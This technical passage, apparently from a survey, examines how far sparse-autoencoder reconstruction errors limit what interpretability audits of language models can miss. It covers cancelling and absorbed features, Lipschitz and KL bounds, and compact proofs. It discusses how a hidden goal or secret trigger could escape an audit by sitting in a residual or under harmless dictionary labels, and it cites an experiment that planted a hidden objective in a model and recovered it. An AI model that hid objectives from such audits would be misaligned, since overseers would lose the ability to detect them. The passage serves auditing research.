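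Delisle and Tan found this pattern in Qwen Scope, a published set of dictionaries for Qwen models. Over all tokens, the unexplained share outside the dominant direction was 92 to 220 times the overall share. When they left out the longest 0.8% of activations, the two shares were almost equal. The second comparison is probably fairer for these dictionaries, because the developers had removed extremely long activations from the training data.

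### Features that cancel

Suppose a residual is the sum of two unprobed features, (5, 0) and (−4.9, 0.1). They add up to (0.1, 0.1), so removing the whole residual moves the activation by only 0.14. Removing either feature alone moves it by about 5, or 35 times as far.

Later layers receive only the sum, so 0.14 times C still limits the effect of replacing x with x̂ in the replacement test. But an auditor who wants to know whether a hidden goal affected an answer needs to know what the model would have done without that one feature, and the bound doesn't cover this.

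Any short vector can be written as the sum of two long ones, so a claim that real features cancel needs further evidence. The best evidence would be other inputs on which each feature fires alone. The residual would have a length of about 5 on those inputs, so a worst-case measurement that included them would reveal the problem.

Delisle and Tan measured strong cancellation among features in SAE dictionaries. SAEs often rebuild the dominant direction from several features that each point only partly along it and whose sideways parts cancel. In the simplest case, two unit-length features lean to opposite sides, and each has a cosine of 0.1 with the dominant direction. To rebuild a component of length 1, each needs a strength of 5. Removing both then causes an error of length 1, while removing only one causes an error of length 5.

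In Qwen-2.5-7B, the squared lengths of the sideways parts in a group of such features added up to 457 times the squared length of their sum. For random groups of features, this ratio was slightly below 1. Delisle and Tan also took the 50 features whose individual removal did the most damage and removed different parts of them:

| Part removed | Rise in loss, one feature at a time, added up | Rise in loss, all 50 at once |
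|---|---|---|
| Sideways parts | 5.07 | 1.98 |
| Parts along the dominant direction | 0.28 | 4.43 |
| Whole features | 5.50 | 5.65 |

Removing the sideways parts together did much less damage than removing them separately, as expected if they cancel. Removing the parts along the dominant direction together did 16 times as much damage as their separate effects would predict. So the effect of removing a group can't be inferred from the effects of removing its members, or vice versa. The experiment tested features in the dictionary, so it doesn't show how often unprobed features cancel inside a residual.

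### Features inside the reconstruction

A dictionary with two elements for every entry of the activation, one for positive values and one for negative values, copies every input exactly. The residual is therefore always zero, and the replacement test shows no change. But the dictionary explains nothing, because its elements are just the activation's own entries.

Limits on the number of active features rule out this dictionary, but they don't prevent a particular unprobed feature from lying entirely within x̂. Suppose a dictionary has elements for politeness and for money, and the model represents bribery as a direction halfway between them. When the bribery feature fires, the dictionary reconstructs it perfectly as a combination of politeness and money, so the auditor sees two harmless labels and no residual.

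Feature absorption, a known fault of SAEs, has a similar effect. It affects pairs in which a specific feature fires only when a general one does. Shi and colleagues present a construction from Chanin and colleagues in which the specific feature's element gradually absorbs the general feature's direction while the reconstruction stays exact. By the end, the general feature's own element doesn't activate when both features are present, which lowers the sparsity penalty because one element is active instead of two.

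In Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found that a dictionary element for words beginning with S did not activate on the word "short", while an element for that particular word did. Removing the "short" element lowered the score of the correct first letter, relative to the average wrong letter, by more than 6 logits. No other element had an effect above 0.5. When they removed only the "begins with S" direction from the "short" element, the effect disappeared. The model was therefore using the general feature on this word, but the dictionary included it in the element for "short".

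*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports a more extreme case on artificial data. When all 3,200 features fired equally often, one SAE design explained about 67% of the variance but had a close match for only three of the features. Most of what it reconstructed came from features with no matching element in the SAE. Another design recovered 99.9% in the same test, so this failure isn't inevitable.

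It therefore helps to distinguish two effects. Removing the residual changes the output by f(x) − f(x − e). Removing an unprobed feature with direction u and strength s changes it by f(x) − f(x − su). For a model whose output is simply the first entry of the activation, an unprobed feature (5, 0) gives:

| Where the feature lies | Residual | Change from removing the residual | Change from removing the feature |
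|---|---|---|---|
| Alone in the residual | (5, 0) | 5 | 5 |
| In the residual with (−4.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.1 | 5 |
| In the reconstruction | (0, 0) | 0 | 5 |

A bound on the effect of e limits the effect of su only if some further condition relates su to e, such as a guarantee that the dictionary is complete. Conversely, a residual can have a large effect without containing any unprobed feature.

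### What residuals contain

Engels and colleagues model an activation as a sum of sparse features plus a dense part, which could be noise or anything else that doesn't fit into a small number of directions. They assume that a dictionary learns the most common features and gets their directions and strengths slightly wrong. The residual then has three parts:

e = missing features + dense part + introduced error.

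The introduced error is the difference between what the learned features contribute and what the dictionary reconstructs for them. If a feature has a strength of 10 and the dictionary reconstructs it at 9, the residual has length 1 and points in a direction the auditor already knows. The replacement test still includes the effect of this error.

Engels and colleagues measured how much of the residual can be predicted linearly from the activation in published SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They used their linear map from the activation to the residual and fitted a second map from the activation to the residual's squared length. They report that about half of the residual vector and more than 90% of its length can be predicted this way, though individual SAEs ranged from 15 to 72% for the vector and from 70 to 95% for the squared length. Shi and colleagues caution that the vector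 figure is an average over the activation's entries, some of which vary more than others, so it isn't necessarily the predictable share of the whole residual.

Missing features would explain why the residual's length is so predictable. If a residual is a sum of perpendicular features with strengths wᵢ, its squared length is the sum of the wᵢ². If each feature is either off or on at a fixed strength sᵢ, then wᵢ² = sᵢwᵢ, so a linear map can compute the squared length exactly. Real features only approximate these conditions.

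In the middle layers, as the dictionary grew with the number of active features per token held fixed, the predictable part of the residual shrank and the rest stayed roughly constant. A larger dictionary should miss fewer features, so Engels and colleagues concluded that the missing features are mostly in the predictable part and that the rest is mostly introduced error.

They checked this by treating SAE reconstructions as activations, running them through the SAE again, and adding known amounts of noise to stand in for the dense part and the introduced error. Their estimates had correlations of 0.98 and 0.90 with the amounts added. But the method failed on sums of random directions, so the conclusion depends on real activations resembling SAE reconstructions.

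Engels and colleagues kept a dictionary's directions fixed and searched for better strengths on each input. This lowered the unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but hardly changed the unpredictable part of the residual. If that part is introduced error, most of it must come from something other than badly chosen strengths.

These results describe ordinary residuals. The experiments used about 247,000 activations, so a feature that occurs once in a million activations would probably not have appeared at all.

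### Which features can stay in a residual

Whether a missing feature stays missing depends partly on what the training objective rewards. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, studied ideal dictionaries, which minimize

average of ‖x − x̂‖² + 2λ × (sum of the feature strengths),

where λ sets how heavily the objective penalizes activity. Strengths can't be negative. Dorrell derived conditions that any such optimum must meet by asking whether an existing element could take over some of a missing feature's pattern of activity. This lowers the error if the two directions are similar enough. But wherever the element was off, its strength can't go below zero, so the whole pattern has to move upward, and the penalty rises.

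If the missing feature varies widely while an element is off, the takeover increases the loss overall. A feature can therefore stay in the residual if this is true for every element, but generally not if it fires only when some element is already on. For example, if a dictionary has an element for dogs but none for labradors, the dog element absorbs the labrador direction at the optimum, even if the two directions are perpendicular. The labrador feature then lies partly inside the reconstruction, under the label "dog". A larger λ loosens the conditions, so more features can stay in the residual. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and Dorrell derived them for ideal dictionaries rather than any particular SAE design.

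Dorrell's theory also implies that if the residual on any training input is longer than λ, adding a new element for that input improves the objective, however rare the input is. An ideal dictionary with unlimited room would thus leave no residual longer than λ on its training data. Real dictionaries have limited room, so an element for a rare input takes the place of one for a more common feature, and frequency again affects which elements the dictionary includes.

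The contents of a residual can also change with the type of text. Dorrell tested a published SAE for GPT-2 small on web text like its training data and found that none of 14 million pairs of features violated the conditions. On code and on French and German Wikipedia, some pairs did. A related test of the residuals found the clearest violations on code, where the SAE failed to capture useful structure related to spaces and indentation. An average measured on web text is therefore a poor guide to what a residual contains on code.

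A residual can contain a feature that controls the model's behavior. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, trained a dictionary on four language models and used it to reconstruct the activations of a fifth, in which they had planted a hidden objective, such as promoting a made-up dessert brand. They then trained a second dictionary on the residual. The planted objective was its top-ranked feature in all six runs, and intervening on the residual's features stopped the planted behavior completely. But the first dictionary left 59% and 73% of the variance unexplained for the two models tested, so the experiment doesn't show that a small residual can contain such an objective.

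### Residuals in subject-verb agreement

Shi and colleagues describe work by Marks and colleagues, who traced circuits for a grammar task. A circuit is the set of features and residuals that a model uses for a particular task. Removing the residuals in the residual stream severely disrupted the model's performance, while removing those in the outputs of attention and MLP blocks disrupted it less.

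A 2025 study of Gemma 2 2B examined one of these tasks more closely. The model had to continue phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate" with a verb that agrees with "girls". The researchers scored it by the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one, and defined a circuit's faithfulness as

F = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

Here m(M) is the full model's score, m(C) is the score when everything outside the circuit has its average value over the dataset, and m(∅) is the score when everything, including the circuit, has its average value. A value of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model.

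The researchers replaced the residuals at the last word before the verb with their averages in all but the last two layers. They then restored some later features to their values in the normal run.

| Features restored | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| None | 0.13 |
| The "plural subject" feature in layer 18 | no improvement |
| The top 25 features in layer 18 | about 0.6 |
| The top 25 features in each of layers 18 and 19 | about 0.8 |
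| The top 3 features in each of layers 16 to 21 | about 1 |

So a small group of known features was enough to undo the damage. The earlier residuals may have mattered because later layers computed these features from them.

Averages were misleading here too. A circuit of about 1,000 features and residuals had a mean faithfulness (F) of 0.83. But on some prompts the full model barely preferred the correct verb, so the denominator of F was close to zero and some values were extreme. On the 16,433 of 50,538 prompts where the model was confident, the mean fell to 0.53. The circuit worked well on about half of these prompts and failed almost completely on the rest, so this mean was not typical either.

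### Other explanations for the damage

The repair alone doesn't show what the residuals contained. Restoring the right features late in the model supplies most of the answer directly, so it might repair damage from almost any cause.

One such cause is that the replacement creates unnatural activations. Giving two dozen residuals their average values at once puts the model in a state that it never reaches on real text, and it might fail for that reason alone. Several of the study's results bear on this:

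- Swapping a single residual for the one from a matching sentence with the other grammatical number also changed the verb score. A real run produced the new residual, so unnaturalness is a weaker explanation here.
- Replacing residuals in four neighboring layers did the most damage in layers 14 to 17 and very little from layer 18 onward. General disruption wouldn't obviously stop at the layer where the important features appear.
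- Setting residuals to zero should be less natural than setting them to their averages. It did more damage when the researchers restored nothing, but less when they restored features from layer 18 onward.
- Replacing residuals in eight neighboring layers often did more damage than replacing the top ten features in each of those layers, even though the features had a higher total importance score.

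The first two results are good evidence that the residuals carried information about the subject's number. The last result suggests that replacing many residuals at once does more damage than their separate importance would predict, perhaps partly because it creates unnatural activations. The drop to 0.13 is therefore an unreliable measure of how much the model depends on that information. Later layers can also compensate for missing parts, which would make some of the smaller effects underestimates.

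The form of the information is also unclear. The residuals may contain ordinary features that the dictionaries missed, but grammatical number is so common that it would be strange for a dozen dictionaries to all miss it. The researchers thought it more likely that the residuals contain unfinished versions of later features, which the model builds up over several layers and which no single-layer dictionary captures until they are complete. They tried to test this with a dictionary shared across layers, but couldn't get it to train well.

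## Assumptions under which a small residual has a small effect

A short residual must have a small effect if the right assumptions hold. The seven that address the failures described so far concern the model's gain, how quickly that gain changes, the residual's direction, randomness and maximum length, the margin between tokens, and where unprobed features lie. No single assumption is enough for an auditor, and different conclusions need different combinations.

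Below, f(x) stands for the logits that the remaining layers compute from x, and Δz = f(x̂) − f(x) is the change in the logits when x̂ replaces x.

### A limit on the gain

Suppose the gain never exceeds L anywhere on the straight line from x to x̂. Each tiny step along the line then changes the logits by at most L times the length of the step, and the steps add up to

‖Δz‖ ≤ L‖e‖.

This is the Lipschitz assumption. It requires nothing of the residual's direction, because L already allows for the worst one.

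The Lipschitz constant L has to hold along the whole line, but the Jacobian at x describes only the starting point. Nair defines the largest gain of that Jacobian as the local Lipschitz constant at x. For the attention head with two tokens and a score gap of 5, the slope is 0.0066 at the starting point but reaches 0.25, 38 times as steep, as attention switches from one token to the other. Dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible activations, so L can exist only for a limited region.

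Multiplying the largest gains of the layers gives a valid L, but Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues caution in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) that it may be much higher than necessary. Testing can't confirm a lower value, because even if a million residuals have gains below 6, an untested one could have a gain above 6. Testing can only disprove a value, as when one residual with a gain of 6 rules out any L below 6.

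### A limit on how quickly the gain changes

If the Jacobian barely changes between x and x̂, the gain at x is a good guide to the whole line. Suppose that moving a distance t away from x changes the Jacobian J by a matrix whose largest gain is at most Mt. The number M limits the curvature of f. At distance t, the first-order prediction goes wrong at a rate of at most Mt, and adding this up over the length of e gives

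‖Δz + J e‖ ≤ ½ M‖e‖².

The logits therefore change by at most

σ₁‖e‖ + ½ M‖e‖²,

where σ₁ is the largest gain at x. For a short residual the squared term is tiny, and σ₁ may be far below L. For a long residual the squared term takes over and the Lipschitz bound is better. Both happen in the attention head, where the slope of the leading token's weight is at most 0.25 at any score gap and changes at a rate of at most 0.096:

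| Reduction in the gap | Actual loss of weight | Curvature bound | Lipschitz bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.011 | 0.055 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.113 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.493 | 1.24 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 0.987 | 4.9 | 2.5 |

A weight can't fall by more than 1, so both bounds are useless in the last two rows.

Li (2026) applied a limit of this kind to small Pythia models in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*. Li changed the strength of features at one layer and predicted which features of the next layer's SAE would be active. The curvature limit settled 59% to 87% of these predictions, and all of those were correct. However, Li estimated M from three points on each line, so the estimate could have missed a sharp bend between them.

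A simpler check compares first-order predictions with measured changes. *Transformer Field Theory* (2026) does this by adding a direction to the residual stream at various strengths and measuring how far the response departs from a straight line.

Such a check is valid only for activations like the ones it used. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) found that transformer blocks can be close to linear on ordinary activations but much less so once linear maps have replaced earlier blocks. After five successive replacements, a linear fit explained 60% of the variance, down from 94%. Replacing activations with reconstructions at several layers could cause the same problem, because later layers would receive activations that the check did not cover.

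### A limit on direction, or another measure of size

The term σ₁‖e‖ assumes that the residual points in the worst direction. Someone who knows that it doesn't can use a smaller number. Suppose a few directions have a gain of 10, all others have a gain of 0.1, and at most 1% of the residual's length ever lies in the high-gain directions. The residual's gain is then at most

√((0.01 × 10)² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.14,

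about 70 times lower than the worst case.

Ordinary residuals often don't point in the worst direction. In an image classifier that Kůr and colleagues tested, the typical gain of the reconstruction error was about a quarter of the largest gain. But this is an average over images, and a limit on the effect has to hold for every input in the set.

A small share of unexplained variance also doesn't mean that the missing directions can be removed without harm. In *Variance Is Not Importance*, 8 of 768 directions held 95% of the variance in a model's activations, but keeping only those 8 raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 47 to 3,441.

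For an input in hand, nobody has to assume anything about direction. One derivative computation along e gives J e without the full Jacobian, and the logits change by at most

‖J e‖ + ½ M‖e‖².

The length of J e measures the residual by its downstream effect. This is often a better measure than the length of e itself, which depends partly on arbitrary choices of scale. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026) gives an example from ReLU networks, which set negative values to zero between layers. Multiplying one hidden unit's activation by 100 and dividing its outgoing weights by 100 leaves the network's output unchanged on every input. An error of the same relative size in that unit becomes 100 times as long but has the same effect on the logits.

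Asiaee tested the consequences for pruning, the removal of units from a trained network. After random rescalings of this kind, ranking units by activation variance led to keeping sets that overlapped no more than expected by chance, whereas ranking them by their effect on the logits led to keeping exactly the same units every time.

A residual's size can also be defined by its effect on output probabilities. By the earlier approximation, the KL divergence from a small error e is about half the probability-weighted variance of the entries of J e. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) describes a test of this approximation that perturbs activations by different distances and compares the predicted KL divergence with the actual value. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) instead measures the effect directly, defining a dictionary's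 reconstruction gap as the average absolute change in loss when the model runs on the reconstruction. Gao and colleagues also used KL divergence and loss, because an SAE with any error at all may miss the features that matter most for behavior.

When size is measured downstream, a bound adds less the closer the measure comes to the full behavioral effect. If "size" means the change in the output, a small size guarantees a small effect by definition, but measuring it requires running the replacement test. A small ‖J e‖ guarantees a small effect only if curvature is also limited. The end-to-end SAEs in GPT-2 small, for example, had long residuals that did little damage up to a certain length and a lot beyond it.

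### Errors that behave like random noise

If residuals have equal variance in every direction, then, at least to first order, the typical gain ‖J‖_F/√d can replace the largest gain, which is usually much higher.

The dictionary computes the residual from the activation, so the same input always produces the same residual. If that residual points in a direction that has a large effect on the output, running the model again won't average the effect out. The effect can only be averaged over different inputs, and that average doesn't bound the effect on any one of them. Estimating the average from random errors may also give too low a value, since SAE residuals in GPT-2 small had up to about twice the gain of random errors.

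A further assumption is that residuals at different positions point in independent directions. If the model adds up residuals of equal length from 100 positions, the sum is typically 10 times as long as one of them when their directions are independent, but 100 times as long when they are all the same. Kůr and colleagues' image classifier averages its activations over 49 locations before the final layer. In their data, the averaged error had about 38% of its greatest possible length, which it would reach if the errors at all locations were identical. Independent errors would have given about 14%, so a calculation that assumed independence would have underestimated the combined error by a factor of 2.7.

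Gurnee's comparison with random errors tests this assumption, but an auditor would have to repeat it on the kind of input that worries them.

### A limit on the longest residual

The bound covers untested inputs only if the size of the residual is at most some number R on every input in the stated set. If L also holds for all of those inputs, each replacement changes the logits by at most LR.

Kůr and colleagues prove a theorem that looks similar but uses an average instead of R. They split a model into an early part that computes activations and a later part with Lipschitz constant L, and show that

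√(average of ‖Δz‖²) ≤ L √(average of ‖e‖²).

The theorem follows from squaring both sides of the Lipschitz bound for each input, averaging over the inputs and taking the square root. It holds for any dictionary, however it was trained. The bound can't be tightened without knowing more about the errors, because both sides are equal when every error points in the direction of largest gain.

The expectation does not show how the effect is distributed over inputs. Suppose the model from the two-number example receives many inputs, always with a margin of 1. The dictionary leaves no residual on 99% of them. On the remaining 1% it leaves the residual (0, 0.5), which changes the logit difference by 2 and reverses the choice. The root-mean-square length of the residual is 0.05, so with a constant of 4 the theorem limits the root-mean-square change in the logit difference to 0.2. The actual change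 equals this limit, which is only a fifth of the margin. Yet the model's choice is reversed on 1% of inputs, and these could all be inputs with a secret trigger.

Kůr and colleagues point out that averaging over a dataset gives a guarantee only for that dataset, so the theorem doesn't cover other kinds of text.

R is hard to find from a sample because inputs outside it may have longer residuals. An auditor can instead set R in advance and measure every residual while the model is in use. The guarantee then applies only to inputs whose residuals are no longer than R, and someone has to examine the others. But the replacement test takes only one more pass through the later layers, so skipping it saves only a modest amount of computation unless L is known and small.

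### From logits to probabilities

A limit on the change in logits gives a limit on KL divergence. Let z be the original logits, p the original probabilities, and

A(z) = log(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …).

The logarithm of each probability is its logit minus A(z). Putting this into the definition of KL divergence leaves

KL = A(z + Δz) − A(z) − p · Δz.

The gradient of A is p, so the KL divergence is the distance between A and its tangent at z. How fast A curves away from the tangent depends on its second derivatives, which form the Jacobian of the softmax, H. As with attention weights, its largest gain never exceeds 1/2. The argument about curvature above, with 1/2 in place of M, then gives

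KL ≤ ¼‖Δz‖² ≤ ¼ L²‖e‖².

*How Much Rank Does LoRA Need?* (Conangla Planes, 2026) proves the inequality between KL and score changes for attention weights, and the same proof works for next-token probabilities. The paper also gives an upper bound of √2‖Δz‖, which is lower when ‖Δz‖ exceeds about 5.7. Conangla Planes stresses that the KL divergence of the attention weights doesn't determine the output error, because later components can enlarge or cancel the change. The inequality bounds behavior only when it is applied to the final softmax.

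In the two-number example, the logit difference changes by 2. Adding the same amount to both logits doesn't affect the probabilities, so this is equivalent to a change of +1 in one logit and −1 in the other. The squared length of that change is 2, which gives a bound of 0.5 nats, compared with a true value of 0.46.

*Constrain Alignment with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method that keeps a model close to a reference model by comparing the two models' SAE features. It gives a looser version of this bound, ½‖Δz‖², because it takes the largest gain of H to be 1. It also assumes that the logit changes are small enough for a quadratic approximation, while the derivation above works for changes of any size.

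With a large vocabulary, even the tighter of these bounds can be very pessimistic. If half of 50,000 logits rise by 0.01 and the other half fall by 0.01, ¼‖Δz‖² is 1.25 nats, although no probability changes by more than about 2% of its value. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) proves a bound that depends only on the spread S, the largest logit change minus the smallest:

KL ≤ S²/8.

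In this example it gives 0.00005 nats, 25,000 times less. It never exceeds ¼‖Δz‖², because S is at most √2‖Δz‖. At temperature T, both bounds are divided by T², so they become useless as T approaches zero and sampling turns into greedy decoding.

Small logit changes imply a small KL divergence, but *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) shows that a small KL divergence alone does not limit how much the logits change. If the probability of one token falls from one in a thousand to one in a million, its log-probability falls by 6.9, but the KL divergence can be as low as 0.006 nats. A replacement test may therefore give a low KL divergence even though the replacement made a rare, dangerous token a thousand times less likely than it is in the original model, which can still produce it.

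For sampled text, the KL bound also improves on the earlier limit nδ for the probability of an outcome. If replacement causes a KL divergence of at most k at every step, whatever text came before, then the KL divergence over n tokens is at most nk. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, then limits the change in the probability of any outcome to

√(nk/2) ≤ LR √(n/8).

Here R has to cover the residuals at all positions together, for every text the model might write. Keeping the change below one percentage point over 1,000 tokens requires LR to be below about 0.0009. Under the formula nδ, LR would have to be below about 0.00003, because nδ grows with n instead of √n.

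### A wide enough margin

A limit on logits doesn't by itself guarantee the same greedy token. When the logits change by Δz, the gap between the top token and any other token changes by the difference between two entries of Δz. If the whole vector is no longer than L‖e‖, this difference is at most √2 L‖e‖, which it reaches when one entry rises and the other falls by the same amount. The top token therefore can't change if

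margin > √2 L‖e‖.

*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) proved that this condition is sufficient for changes to a classifier's input. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) shows that no weaker condition is sufficient when only L is known about the network. A wide margin guarantees nothing unless L is known. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks designed to have small Lipschitz constants, explains that a standard network can have a larger margin than these networks and still lose it after a much smaller change to the input.

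The two-number example fails this condition, because the bound permits a change of about 2 and the margin is only 1. (If the two logits move by equal and opposite amounts, L for the pair is 4/√2, so √2 L is 4, the constant used earlier.)

Anyone can read the margin on a tested input from the logits. On untested inputs it may be arbitrarily small, so the condition will fail somewhere in almost any large set. Asiaee therefore proves a guarantee about the share of inputs instead. For any ε,

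share of inputs with a different top token ≤ share with a margin of at most 2ε + D/ε²,

where D is the average squared length of Δz. A top token can change only if its margin was narrow or some logit moved by more than ε, and the last term limits how often the logits move that far. In the case where the dictionary fails on 1% of inputs, D is 0.02 and every margin is 1. Taking ε just below 0.5 gives a limit of about 8%. This is a correct and fairly useful limit on how often the choice changes, but it doesn't identify the inputs.

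Margins also matter inside the model if an auditor looks at which features are active at a later layer. The SAEs in Li's main experiments keep a fixed number of the highest-scoring features and set the rest to zero. When Li removed one feature, the set of active features at the next layer changed in 74% to 89% of cases. When a feature crossed the cutoff, its strength typically changed 6 to 10 times as much as its score. A Lipschitz bound on the scores therefore doesn't guarantee that the same features stay active.

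### Unprobed features that lie in the residual and don't cancel

The assumptions so far limit the effect of removing e. To limit the effect of an unprobed feature, an auditor must also assume that the feature lies in the residual and that nothing else in the residual cancels it.

If the residual e is a sum of perpendicular features, its squared length is the sum of their squared lengths, so no feature is longer than e. Removing any one feature then changes the logits by at most L‖e‖, provided the Lipschitz constant L holds along the line on which that feature shrinks to zero, which isn't the line from x to x̂.

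Some overlap between features is tolerable. If the residual consists of two features whose directions have a cosine of −c, neither can be longer than

‖e‖ / √(1 − c²).

With c = 0.5, a feature can be up to 1.15 times as long as the residual, and with c = 0.99, up to about 7 times. In the earlier cancellation example, (5, 0) and (−4.9, 0.1) point in almost exactly opposite directions, so the formula allows a feature up to 49 times as long as the residual. If the feature lies in the reconstruction instead, the residual's length does not limit the feature's length.

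Li's results show that changes in the residual and the reconstruction can also offset each other. When features crossed the cutoff, their contribution to the reconstruction typically changed 1.25 to 1.72 times as much as the activation itself, and the residual changed in the opposite direction, removing the excess. Li then used two methods to predict the new feature strengths, put each set of predictions into the model with the old residual, and measured how well this reproduced the intervention's effect on subject-verb agreement. The method that predicted the strengths more accurately had an average error of 0.285 logits on this effect, compared with 0.146 for the less accurate method and 0.237 for assuming no effect. Treating features and residual as separate contributions can therefore be seriously misleading even when the feature strengths are nearly right.

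This assumption is the hardest to check because a direct test would need a list of the features the model uses. Researchers can plant a known feature and see where the dictionary puts it, or train a second dictionary on the residual, as Wu and Che did with a planted objective. Finding a feature in the reconstruction under the wrong label would disprove the assumption, but failing to find one would be weak evidence for it, since the same methods may miss the same features.

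### Which assumptions are enough for which conclusion

In this table, L and M must hold along every line the conclusion involves, and R limits the residuals at all replaced positions together.

| Conclusion | Sufficient assumptions |
|---|---|
| On one input with a known residual, the logits change by at most L‖e‖ | Lipschitz constant |
| On that input, they change by at most ‖J e‖ + ½M‖e‖² | Curvature limit and a measured J e |
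| The root-mean-square logit change over a kind of text is small | Lipschitz constant and a small root-mean-square residual; or noise-like residuals, a curvature limit and short residuals |
| On every input in a set, KL is at most ¼L²R² | Lipschitz constant and a worst-case limit R |
| The greedy token stays the same on every input in the set | The same, and a margin above √2 LR on every input |
| The greedy text stays the same | The same, with such a margin at every position of the text |
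| The probability of any outcome over n sampled tokens changes by at most LR√(n/8) at temperature 1 | Lipschitz constant and a limit R, for every text the model might write |
| Removing any one unprobed feature changes the logits by at most LR | Lipschitz constant, a worst-case limit R, and perpendicular unprobed features that make up the residual |

A limit on direction can replace L with a smaller number in the rows about replacing x with x̂, if it holds along the whole of each line. This doesn't work for the last row, because a single feature may point in a high-gain direction even if the whole residual doesn't.

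## How tight the bounds are when they are computed

A bound on the effect of a residual is useful only if someone can compute a small enough Lipschitz constant L for a real model. The standard method gives values of L far too large for the bound to rule anything out. Tighter methods exist, but so far they cover only single attention heads, single layers or small models.

### Multiplying the layers' constants

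The simplest value for L is the product of the layers' largest gains. If a model has 32 layers and each can lengthen an error by at most 30%, then

L = 1.3³² ≈ 4,400,

and a residual of length 0.5 could change the logits by up to 2,200. The top token's lead is usually a few units. To guarantee the token when the lead is 5.9, the median that Du and colleagues found at stable positions in TinyLlama, the residual would have to be shorter than 0.001.

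An error reaches this limit only if it leaves every layer in the direction that the next layer stretches most. Virmaux and Scaman (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, lowered the product by measuring how well these directions match in plain networks, which alternate matrices with simple nonlinear functions. According to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), if the directions are random and each matrix stretches one direction far more than all others, the limit falls by a factor of about π wherever two layers meet. For ten layers, that is a factor of about 30,000.

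The refinement helped less on real networks. It lowered the product by up to a factor of 8, and the bounds for image classifiers such as AlexNet remained extremely large. Virmaux and Scaman left open whether the true constants were also large. Mismatched directions would probably help less in a transformer than in a plain network, because an error that does not lie along the direction a block stretches still passes through the addition step at full length.

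The exact Lipschitz constant would show how tight a bound is, but Virmaux and Scaman proved that computing it is NP-hard. No known method can do so for every network in time polynomial in the network's size. Researchers therefore try to bound the constant from above and below. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023), for example, uses the product of the layer constants as the upper bound. Any measured gain is a lower bound. Castin and colleagues note that the known upper bounds for plain networks appear to be much larger than the true constants.

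### Proofs about models that find the largest number

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) give the closest worked example of bounding what an interpretation leaves out. They trained 151 tiny transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each model had one layer with one attention head, and no MLP or normalization.

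Gross and colleagues first worked out how the models did this. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4.

They then used this explanation to prove lower bounds on each model's accuracy over all 16.8 million possible sequences. They computed the explained part of the model exactly and assumed the unexplained part took whatever values would reduce accuracy most. This is much like computing x̂ exactly and assuming the worst about e, except that the unexplained part is in the model's weights instead of an activation. The table gives averages over the 151 models.

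| Method | Proven accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every sequence | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers, assuming the worst order | 95.31% | 34 million |
| Use the explanation to check fewer combinations | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, with a separate worst case for each part of the calculation | 34.9% | 2 million |
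| Approximate the direct path and bound the error crudely | 0.0003% | 2 million |

The models are the same in every row, so the fall from 99.92% to almost nothing comes entirely from the proofs.

The fourth method loses half of the third method's guarantee because it combines worst cases that can't occur together. Suppose two parts of the calculation depend on the same input number, and the first is worst when that number is 5 and the second when it is 60. Adding the two worst values gives a valid limit, but no input can produce both. The third method first moves the part that depends mainly on the shared number into one of the two terms, so most of the calculation uses a single value for that number.

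The last row concerns the direct path, which carries the final input number to the output without going through attention. This path contributes almost nothing to the models' performance. Yet a proof that approximated it and bounded the error using the largest singular value alone could certify only about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences. A more careful bound on the same kind of error raised the proven accuracy to 63.3%.

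Testing and proving show the same contrast for a second component, the small effect of a number's position in the sequence on its attention score. The entries of this component average 0.31, while a number's score rises by 1.24 when the number rises by 1. Removing the component changed the average accuracy only from 99.92% to 99.93%. But the shorter proofs keep it and must allow for the order of numbers in which it does the most harm.

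### How small errors compound in a proof

Gross and colleagues call the main obstacle "compounding structureless errors", and their analysis of the attention scores shows how it arises. The scores for every pair of numbers form a 64-by-64 table, the product of four matrices. In the model they studied most closely, the table's largest singular value was about 7,440 and the next was about 15, so nearly all of the table is a single pattern in which larger numbers get higher scores.

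To use this pattern in a proof, they had to bound everything else in the table. They split each of the four matrices into its strongest patterns and a remainder, and computed exactly every product containing at least one strong pattern. This left the product of the four remainders, each of which looked like noise. They then had to bound how far this product could favor one number over another, which is the largest difference between two entries in the same row.

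Multiplying the four remainders together gives 1.85. The shorter proofs try to avoid this multiplication, which takes a lot of compute for a large vocabulary, so they need a limit that takes less. On the same scale, raising a number by 1 raises its score by about 7, which gives the last column of this table.

| How the leftover difference is bounded | Limit | Expressed as a difference between numbers |
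|---|---|---|
| Multiply everything and look (the true value) | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply everything, then use the largest singular value | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Multiply the four largest singular values | 43 | 6 |
| Multiply the four Frobenius norms | 2,732 | 390 |

With the limit of 43, the proof can't rule out that noise makes the head score a number above one that is six larger. With the limit of 2,732, it can't even rule out that the head scores 0 above 63. The noise's actual effect is about a third of the step between consecutive numbers.

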